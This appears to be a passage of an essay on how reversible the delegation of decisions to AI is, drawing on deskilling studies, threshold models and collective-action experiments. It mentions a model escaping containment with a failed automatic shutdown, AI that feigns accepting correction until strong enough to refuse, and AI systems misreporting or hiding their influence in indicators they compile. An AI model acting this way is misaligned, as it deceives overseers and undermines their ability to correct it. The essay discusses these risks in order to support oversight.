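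Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This could mean that people like having someone else decide, or that they notice the harm only later. Some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". They might well have given the conversation a thumbs-up if they had rated it before sending the messages.

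## Signs that a transfer is becoming hard to reverse

A ministry that regrets delegating its road planning to AI may find it harder to go back than someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote and can write the next one alone. The three obstacles that Boudreaux described to RAND are unwilling AI systems, lost skills and the cost of removal. People can check for these by testing whether AI systems accept correction, measuring how well staff work without them, and switching a system off for a while to see what losses its absence causes.

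These tests all measure reversal capacity, meaning the skills, institutions, legal standing and technical means needed to take decisions back from AI systems. Besides such tests, Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum human presence in the groups that decide high-stakes matters, such as military action and critical infrastructure, partly so that those decisions stay reversible. This quota would be easy to check, but a ministry could meet it with officials who have never planned a road and might be unable to take that work back from AI.

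Testing whether AI systems accept correction probably gives the weakest evidence of the three. A system that refused to stop would be an obvious warning, but one that intended to keep power would have good reason to accept every correction until it was strong enough to refuse, roughly as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Developers therefore also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to learn "what the model's actual goals are", but notes that research by Anthropic and others has found the chain of thought an unreliable guide to a model's motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in the chain of thought.

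### What doctors can do without AI

Skills are easier to measure, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without the AI in the three months before the centres adopted it with those they did without it in the three months after.

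*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of those done afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall was still associated with the AI's introduction after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

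If using AI caused the fall in the doctors' unaided detection rate, they lost about a fifth of that rate within months. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the difference. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

A later Norwegian trial didn't find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

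| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after losing the AI differed significantly from its rate before getting it. Six doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

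Both results may be right, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work by doctors who were still using AI on other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after doctors had lost access to the AI. They suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors have to manage alone again. The Norwegian design is therefore a better test of whether doctors could cope with losing AI.

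The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, though. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is roughly compatible with a fall from 28 to 23 percent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group may have been improving with practice over the two years, which could have hidden some loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in unaided detection but has the same problem.

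Learning with AI need not be harmful either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with an AI system later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality, although the study included only six doctors.

In all this evidence, AI only assisted the doctors. It drew boxes on a screen, while the doctor still steered the instrument, decided what to remove and removed it. An official who signs an AI system's list of roads gets much less practice. The Norwegian doctors had also each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so they had a skill to return to. Skills also disappear when people retire without successors, so besides testing its staff, a ministry should count the people who could do the work unaided and estimate how long it would take to train more.

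### Pausing one company's training

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, a rare public demonstration of the technical means of stopping AI. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model that was supposed to be offline had found a way to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools until it had fixed the problem and tested the fixes. It abandoned that model's training run and planned to start a new one.

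In the first attempt to stop that model, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. A month earlier, according to Fortune, OpenAI had announced a procedure under which monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff would immediately pause the run if they couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September run lasted nearly three times as long as those two limits combined.

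OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central halt mechanism that connects to every research workload in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of somebody or something deciding to intervene. OpenAI designed it to work even when other systems fail, and to stop the models if the mechanism itself goes down. This is an improvement on a shutdown that didn't happen, but the 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and agree that it is serious.

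The company also showed that it could stop more than once and start again. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access before resuming. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company had already halted development once that summer and expects to have to "hit pause" again.

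None of this shows much about whether an economy could withdraw AI. A training run produces a future model, and few people outside the company depend on the run from day to day. The announced suspension didn't cover ChatGPT. The 11-day pause didn't force any hospital to read its scans by hand or any ministry to find planners. It mostly caused delay and wasted computing, and those losses fell on the company that made the decision.

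OpenAI also controlled everything it needed to switch off. A government trying to withdraw AI from an economy would have to deal with many suppliers, including foreign ones, and models that customers run on their own computers. If it stopped only one supplier, customers could move to another within days. The government would also have to be willing to act. Condon reports that during OpenAI's pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown.

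### Practising a withdrawal

A better test would take AI away from people who rely on it. Suppose the transport ministry receives ten urgent repair requests a week, which its AI system normally ranks. Once a year, the ministry switches the system off, leaves officials with a backlog of ten requests, and times how long they take to clear it by hand while new requests keep arriving. If they can handle 15 requests a week, they clear the backlog in two weeks. At 12 a week they need five weeks, at 11 they need ten, and at ten they never clear it.

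Most of the warning would come late. The fall from 15 to 12 adds three weeks to the recovery, and the fall from 12 to 11 adds another five. Nobody would notice this in ordinary years, because the AI system would clear every request on time.

To address Boudreaux's concern about cost, the ministry could also record how much it spent on temporary staff during the exercise, which other departments' systems stopped working, and whether its contract allowed it to leave. If the cost of a week without AI rose from a week's budget to half a year's, reversal would be getting harder even if every official was still competent. The ministry couldn't infer the cost of leaving permanently from the cost of one week, though, since staff may tolerate long hours only if they know when the exercise ends. And because of hysteresis, going back permanently may require the ministry to build things it didn't need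 when it first delegated.

Switching off an AI system to test whether people can manage without it has drawbacks. Some roads will stay broken for longer when officials rank repairs by hand, and a hospital could hardly switch off a system that prevents deaths just to test its doctors. It could test one ward at a time, or have doctors decide copies of old cases without the system. The tests would also give people practice, so officials who rank repairs by hand every year would be less likely to forget how.

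### Critical slowing down

The ministry's recoveries are getting longer, which resembles critical slowing down, where systems near certain kinds of tipping point recover more slowly from small shocks. A ball in a steep bowl quickly rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and if it becomes flat, the ball doesn't return at all. Someone who couldn't see the bowl might still learn about its shape from how long the ball takes to return.

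In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed that similar signals might appear before sudden changes in systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets. The simplest mathematical version is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + noise.

Here *x* is how far the system is from its normal state, *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step, and the noise is a new random shock at each step, with average zero and variance *s*². If *a* is 0.5, half of any disturbance disappears in one step, while if *a* is 0.9, more than half remains after six steps. The tipping point is at *a* = 1, where disturbances stop dying away.

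Slow recovery also makes the system vary more, because old shocks are still present when new ones arrive. Each step multiplies the old variance by *a*² and adds *s*². Once the variance settles at a constant *V*, this means *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives *V* = *s*²/(1 − *a*²). At *a* = 0.5 the variance is about 1.3*s*², and at *a* = 0.9 it is about 5.3*s*². Successive values also become more alike, since the correlation between one value and the next is *a*.

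Rising variance alone is a poor warning sign. If *a* stays at 0.5 but the shocks become twice as large, the variance again rises to about four times its earlier value, even though the system recovers as quickly as before. The correlation would distinguish the two cases, but estimating it takes a lot of data. With 20 yearly observations, an estimate of 0.6 wouldn't be surprising whether the true value was 0.5 or 0.9.

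The method sometimes works. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added largemouth bass to an American lake and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. They reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) that the signals appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing. But they knew which lake they were disturbing and roughly what would happen to it.

Looking for warning signals in past collapses can be misleading. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that had not been getting less stable and selected the ones that collapsed by chance. Common indicators gave false alarms unusually often in this group. A run of shocks in one direction can look like a system that has stopped recovering, so a researcher who studies only collapses may conclude that the signals predict them. In *Quantifying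 limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings found that the usual indicators could have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

False alarms matter most when real tipping points are rare. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 public bodies are close to a tipping point, and an indicator flags 80 percent of those but also 20 percent of the rest. It will flag 4 bodies in danger and 19 that aren't. A minister who acted on every warning would be wrong about five times out of six, and might soon start ignoring the warnings.

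### Why a steady drift might give no signal

A steady drift of authority to AI systems violates several assumptions behind critical slowing down. The theory assumes that the system has a normal state to which it returns, and that this state loses stability slowly compared with the time recovery takes. If people's share of decisions falls by two percentage points a year, there may be no such state. A scandal might lead officials to take back some decisions for a month before the share returned to its downward path. It could return equally fast every time until people decided nothing. There would be no slowdown to warn of this, because no stable arrangement would be breaking down.

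The same drift could cause a false alarm. When a series falls every year, each value is close to the one before it, so an analyst who forgot to remove the trend would find a correlation near 1 between successive values. To remove the trend, the analyst must judge which movements are part of it and which are shocks, and in a short series different judgements can give opposite answers.

Real institutions also learn from shocks and change their rules, so the next shock hits a different system. And AI may change faster than anyone can collect observations. If a new model came out every few months, there would be little time to measure how an institution using the previous one recovered from a shock.

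It also matters which arrangement's recovery people measure. If a ministry goes back to its AI system within an hour of an outage, the quick recovery shows that the *automated* arrangement is stable. A more useful measure would be how long temporary delegations last. Suppose officials hand routine decisions to AI during a staff shortage and take them back after two weeks. In a later shortage they wait three months, and in the next one they never take them back. People could see this trend without estimating *a*, though three shortages wouldn't prove that it would continue.

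### Democracies that recovered

Political scientists have recorded many cases of another gradual loss of control, the slide of a country towards autocracy. *When autocratization is reversed* (Marina Nord and colleagues, 2025) examines how often countries reverse such slides. It uses data from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries' electoral democracy from 0 to 1. An episode of autocratization is a sustained decline totalling at least 0.1. If substantial democratisation closely follows the decline and is connected with it, the two together count as a "U-turn".

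One study found 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023, in which a country moved toward autocracy and then back toward democracy. About 52 percent of all episodes of autocratization became U-turns, as did 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. Democracy returned to its earlier level or higher in about 90 percent of the U-turns, so roughly 47 percent of all the episodes ended in full recovery.

In Zambia, one of the recent cases, opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema spent four months in jail in 2017 and won the presidency in 2021. An observer in 2017 could have correctly reported that courts, police and journalists were all under pressure, but would have been wrong to infer that the country had passed a point of no return.

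The rates are evidence that gradual political decline is often reversible, but some U-turns depended on international intervention, and others began in countries that were already undemocratic. Recovery also may not last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr argue that most of the recent recoveries they examined were soon followed by renewed decline. The share of countries that recovered is also not the same as *p*, people's best chance of recovery. Some countries that stayed autocratic might have recovered if their opposition had chosen a better strategy, while others may never have had a realistic chance.

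The comparison with AI could fail because autocrats rely on soldiers, tax collectors and judges, any of whom may change sides. Autocrats also grow old and quarrel over who comes next. An opposition that wins power finds a civil service that still knows how to govern. When Hichilema took office, he had to replace many of the people at the top, but he didn't have to train a new generation to run a treasury. If AI systems did most of the state's work, a new government might win an election easily and still have only those same AI systems to carry out its orders.

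Countries sliding towards autocracy have also had neighbours that weren't, so exiles could organise abroad and foreign governments could apply pressure or send advisers. Such outside support would help less if every country delegated to AI at about the same time.

Reversing a transfer to AI might be easier than removing an autocrat in one respect. Many autocrats cling to office because they expect to lose their freedom or fortune if they leave. An AI system that reliably accepted correction would have no such fear and would even help with its own replacement. We therefore can't infer from the U-turn rates whether reversing a transfer would be easier or harder overall, but they are a good reason not to treat a long decline as proof that nothing can be done.

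### Late, manipulated and automated indicators

Even a good indicator may arrive too late. A ministry would see a shortage of planners coming years earlier by tracking enrolment in planning courses than by counting its experienced planners. Yearly figures may also be too infrequent for AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed so much between August and November 2026 that an annual audit completed in August would have been out of date by November.

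Indicators also become less informative when people have a reason to improve them, a problem associated with the economist Charles Goodhart. If a ministry lost funding whenever it failed its yearly exercise without AI, it might hold the exercise in a quiet month, or keep one excellent team for it and let everybody else's skills decline. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An unannounced exercise, with staff chosen at random by an outsider, would be harder to prepare for.

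The most awkward problem is that AI systems may compile the indicators, as Claude did for Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads. Even without deception, if a model tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake or human contribution, another copy of it will probably do the same, and the error will appear in every report. A system trying to hide its influence would be in a good position to do so, especially if people had stopped collecting their own figures.

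People can reduce this risk by checking a sample of the underlying records themselves, which requires that they still know how to read them. They can also rely more on tests whose results they experience directly. An AI system could misreport how many repair requests the ministry's officials can rank without it, but officials who had just spent ten weeks clearing a backlog by hand would know the report was wrong.

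## Where to stop when the threshold is unknown

Officials who have cleared a backlog by hand know how well they can manage without AI today, but they don't know which further delegation would leave them unable to take back control of their decisions. As long as that threshold is unknown, they can only weigh the benefits of each delegation against the chance that it will cross the threshold.

### A hundred steps and one hidden threshold

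Suppose a society can make 100 delegations in a fixed order, each worth 1 unit. One of them, equally likely to be any of the 100, takes the society past the point of no return. Crossing that point subtracts 50 units, and gains from later delegations don't count.

Seen from the start, the chance that the society is still on the safe side after *k* steps is (100 − *k*)/100, and only then does the next step's gain count. The chance that the next step is the one that crosses is 1/100, so its expected cost is 50/100, or 0.5. Adding that step to the plan is therefore worth

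(100 − *k*)/100 − 0.5.

The first step is worth 0.5, the 26th is worth 0.25 and the 51st is worth nothing, so the best plan is to stop after 50 steps, for an expected value of 12.75. Someone who knew the threshold would stop just short of it and gain 49.5 on average.

The best plan also has an even chance of ending in disaster, because half the possible thresholds lie within the first 50 steps. This risk is acceptable only because the loss from crossing the threshold is no greater than the benefit of 50 delegations. If the loss equaled the benefit of 80 delegations, the society should stop at step 20, and if it equaled the benefit of 100 or more, the society should not delegate at all. Many people would probably consider permanently losing the power to decide much worse than losing the benefit of 100 delegations.

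In the model, each safe step makes the next one riskier, even though a run of safe steps can feel reassuring. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, call this reassurance a "pseudo-learning effect", because surviving so far is good news about where the tipping point lies. After 40 safe steps, the threshold's average position has moved from 50.5 to 70.5. But the society has moved forward 40 steps, so the average distance to the threshold has shrunk from 50.5 steps to 30.5, and the chance that the next step crosses it has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 60.

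All this depends on the assumption that every position is equally likely. The table gives the best number of steps under other beliefs.

| Belief about the threshold | Crossing costs 50 | Crossing costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at each of the 100 steps | 50 | 0 |
| Equally likely at each of the last 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| A 1 percent chance at every step, whatever came before | 100 | 0 |
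| An even chance of no threshold, otherwise equally likely at each step | 100 | 80 |

People who agree that crossing the threshold would mean a loss of 120 could recommend 0, 50 or 80 delegations, and we have no records of earlier societies from which to judge who is right.

Quinn's self-torturer goes too far because he judges one step at a time, but judging this way can also make people stop too early. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies in the first ten steps and a 50% chance that there is no threshold. If crossing it means a loss of 50, each of the first ten steps has a negative expected value on its own, but taking all 100 steps has an expected value of 27.75.

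The model also leaves out the delay between crossing the threshold and seeing the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare the problem to skating on thin ice, where the first crack may come before the ice breaks. They study a planner who sees only the break, and they call the chance that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". Suppose a society stops when there is a 50 percent chance that it has already crossed the threshold, and a crossing would have a 20 percent chance of becoming obvious each year. After five years with no sign of a crossing, the legacy has fallen to about 25 percent.

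How a society should respond to a large legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. If retreating would do little good, Liski and Salanié find that a larger legacy justifies going further, because the society may as well collect the gains while it can. If retreating would help, the best policy may be to pull back sharply, wait while the legacy falls, and then resume, possibly going beyond the earlier level. So believing that people have probably already lost control to AI is not enough to justify either resignation or retreat. Waiting also reduces the legacy only if a crossing would eventually become visible, and a society might lose the power to decide and see no sign of it for many years.

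### What waiting is worth

In the 100-step model, learning exactly where the threshold is would raise the expected value from 12.75 to 49.5. Learning only which half it is in would raise the expected value to 25 and remove the danger. The society would take 50 safe steps if the threshold was in the second half and none if it was in the first. So it could be worth giving up a good deal to learn more about the threshold before going on.

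Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general argument of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain, delaying can be best, even at some loss, if there is a chance to learn more. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping the choice open while information is still coming in.

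Suppose the transport ministry could permanently close its planning department and leave the work to AI. This would save 2 million euros this year. From next year on, the arrangement would be worth either 10 million or minus 6 million in total, with equal probability. Closing the department now is worth 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 million on average, so a ministry that compared only "now" with "never" would go ahead. But waiting a year to find out which case holds is worth 5 million on average, because the ministry could then close the department only in the good case.

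Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning if one postpones a decision. If the ministry waited without learning anything, it would close the department next year for an expected 2 million, so the quasi-option value is 5 − 2 = 3 million. It can never be negative, since people can ignore information they don't need. The overall advantage of waiting is only 1 million, because the ministry gives up this year's savings. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for this overall advantage instead.

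The quasi-option value disappears if the ministry would learn nothing from waiting that could change its decision. It also disappears if waiting is itself irreversible. If the last planners will retire during the year whatever the ministry does, the ministry will have to rely on AI next year even in the bad case, so waiting keeps no choice open. The OECD describes a milder version of this problem for climate change, where acting means spending money that can't be recovered and waiting lets the planet warm.

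Simply stopping at step 50 would reveal nothing about where the threshold is, so a government that postpones a delegation should be able to say what it expects to learn and how. It might run the old and new arrangements side by side for a year, or test whether its staff could take the work back.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the original proofs covered all-or-nothing decisions and benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Delegation is often a matter of degree, and economists have since found cases in which the prospect of learning justifies a larger first commitment. Narain and colleagues think these cases are special and probably unimportant in practice. The size of the effect also varies. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered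 considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### What groups do when nobody can name the line

The discussion so far has assumed that one decision-maker chooses for everybody. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how groups cope with a hidden threshold. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student 11 euros to spend, plus 20 euros in a separate fund. Each student could buy ten poker chips at 10 cents each and another ten at 1 euro each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost 15 euros. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made pledges that nobody enforced.

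When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups had no chance of avoiding the loss and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. On average, these groups proposed a target of 166 chips and pledged about 158, but bought 77.

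If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other players buy 135 chips in total, a player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves 1 euro and loses 15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it. With the 5-cent payment, that player gets back 20 cents for each euro spent. The chip is worth 2 euros to the group, but most of that goes to the other players.

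By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and their results matched this prediction almost exactly.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
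|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 range still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss.

The participants were students playing once for small sums, while AI companies are fewer, richer and able to watch one another for years. But the companies face a similar incentive, because each can tell itself, perhaps correctly, that its next model adds very little to the danger. The results also suggest that cooperation depends less on agreeing how bad a loss of control would be than on agreeing at what point it would happen, and forecasts about AI are far less precise than "145 to 155".

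A warning that arrives partway through may help a little. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. Some groups knew that the fund had to reach 120 dollars, while others knew only that the threshold lay between 0 and 240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed this range. Ninety percent of the groups that knew the threshold contributed at least 120 dollars, compared with 30 percent of those that stayed uncertain. Of the groups warned that the range was 84 to 156 dollars, 40 percent contributed that much. Of those given a range of 108 to 132, 70 percent did, but with only ten groups per condition this increase could have been due to chance. The narrower warning clearly increased the amount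 contributed, but only two of the ten groups that received it reached the 132 dollars that would have made them safe.

In all these experiments, the players at least knew the range and the odds. Nobody knows either for AI, and *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on whether groups do worse without that knowledge.

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) offers a more hopeful result. It models people sharing a freshwater reservoir that salt water will ruin if they draw too much. They don't know how much is too much, but they know that their present use is safe. If that use is valuable enough to them, staying there can be an equilibrium, meaning that no user gains by taking more while the others hold back. The present level then serves as a limit everyone can identify. When users do expand, they do it once and tend to go too far. Small steps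 wouldn't protect them, since each would reveal only whether they had crossed the threshold, not how close they were. Holding the transfer to AI at today's level might work in the same way, but only if people know that this level is safe, which delayed effects make hard to know.

### Lines that people choose

Barrett and Dannenberg describe the loss at a tipping point as a punishment imposed by nature. If nobody knows where that punishment begins, people can set their own at a known point. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a fine of 1 euro for each chip short of 20 would have made it worthwhile for every player to buy all 20. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, worked similarly by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

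A public line can sometimes hold with much less enforcement. In 1960, the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers disarmed drastically. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) marvelled that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Israel didn't use one in 1973, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Schelling argues, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, that these weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. A small nuclear bomb can do less damage than a large conventional air raid, so a line based only on damage would have been somewhere else.

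The nuclear line has the advantage that it is clear whether and when someone has crossed it. Nobody has to prove that a particular bomb would lead to catastrophe. An arbitrary limit on delegation could help in the same way. If a law requires the transport ministry to keep ten planners, the number may have no deep justification, but an official who wants nine has to propose changing the law. Without the law, the official could let one planner retire and correctly argue that losing one makes hardly any difference.

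The comparison is limited because the nuclear line is at zero use, while governments and companies have already delegated a great deal to AI, often through software updates that few people notice. Schelling also acknowledged that the sixty years without a nuclear attack might have been luck rather than an achievement.

The minimum levels of human participation that Moon and Boudreaux recommend would be such chosen lines. They think each field's minimum should reflect what it needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible, so they don't propose one number for every field. For the transport ministry's five-member committee, the obvious minimum is three humans, enough to win a vote on their own. No minimum is obvious for a ministry's staff, so somebody would have to pick one.

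In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. The company expects it would slow or pause its own work if other developers near the front verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic admits this is harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who was in front.

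The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) points out that Anthropic was calling for an emergency brake while selling Claude as a productivity revolution. That is a reason to watch what the company does, but a weak argument against the brake. A more serious problem is that Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but specifies none of them. OpenAI's pause in September had an obvious trigger because a model had escaped its test environment. Gradual delegation may never produce an event like that, so the companies would have to choose a trigger in advance.

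A pause in development wouldn't stop delegation either. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improved again, because most of the economy has yet to adopt the AI that already exists. During a pause, the ministry could still dismiss its last planners and rely on last year's model.

### Competition, lost lives and false assurance

The most obvious objection is that people will move any line they have drawn once keeping to it becomes expensive. Northline might promise to keep human managers, then drop the promise when Southway takes its customers. This is a serious problem for voluntary promises, so verification and penalties matter more than the line's exact position. But lines can also become stricter. Hurlstone and colleagues note that governments agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C, and within a year were discussing 1.5°C.

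A permanent limit on delegation would also be a mistake, because people couldn't adjust it as they learned more. An earlier version of Guillouet and Martimort's paper (2022) discusses the precautionary principle as a constitutional commitment to prudent action. A reasonable compromise, modeled on constitutions, would let a government tighten the limit by an ordinary vote but require a larger majority, and evidence of a kind it had named beforehand, to loosen it. Loosening should be harder because an unnecessary restriction is usually easier to undo than a delegation.

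Caution can also cause deaths. If an AI system would save 2,000 lives a year in a country's hospitals, delaying it for three years would lead to 6,000 deaths, and the people who die would gain nothing from their descendants' greater freedom. Suppose the delay lowers the chance of permanently losing control by 1 in 10,000. Then it is justified only if that loss would be at least as bad as 60 million deaths. Someone who cares about all future generations may well think it would be, but the same reasoning could justify blocking almost any useful technology because of a tiny, invented probability.

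The 100-step model treats all delegations as equal, but I think the better response is to distinguish between them. A system that reads scans, and that doctors could replace within a month, may save many lives while barely affecting people's ability to take decisions back. Letting AI systems choose their own successors, or audit one another without human checks, probably saves fewer lives directly and puts that ability at much greater risk. Limiting only the second kind would give up less of AI's value than limiting both. Some conflict between saving lives and keeping control would remain, since faster AI research might also lead to faster cures.

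A line in the wrong place can also make people feel safe when they aren't. Hurlstone and colleagues stress that, despite the wording of the 2009 agreement, there is no scientific view that 2°C is the threshold for dangerous climate change. Precise numbers for AI could mislead in the same way. The model of skill in *The enrichment paradox*, calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, has a critical threshold of about 0.85. A regulator who wrote that figure into law might treat 0.84 as safe. In the 100-step model, a society that cautiously stopped at step 30 would still have a 30 percent chance of having already crossed the threshold.

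A limit should therefore never replace the tests that might show it is wrong. The ministry that must keep ten planners should still switch off its AI system once a year, and if ten people can't clear the backlog, it should hire more.
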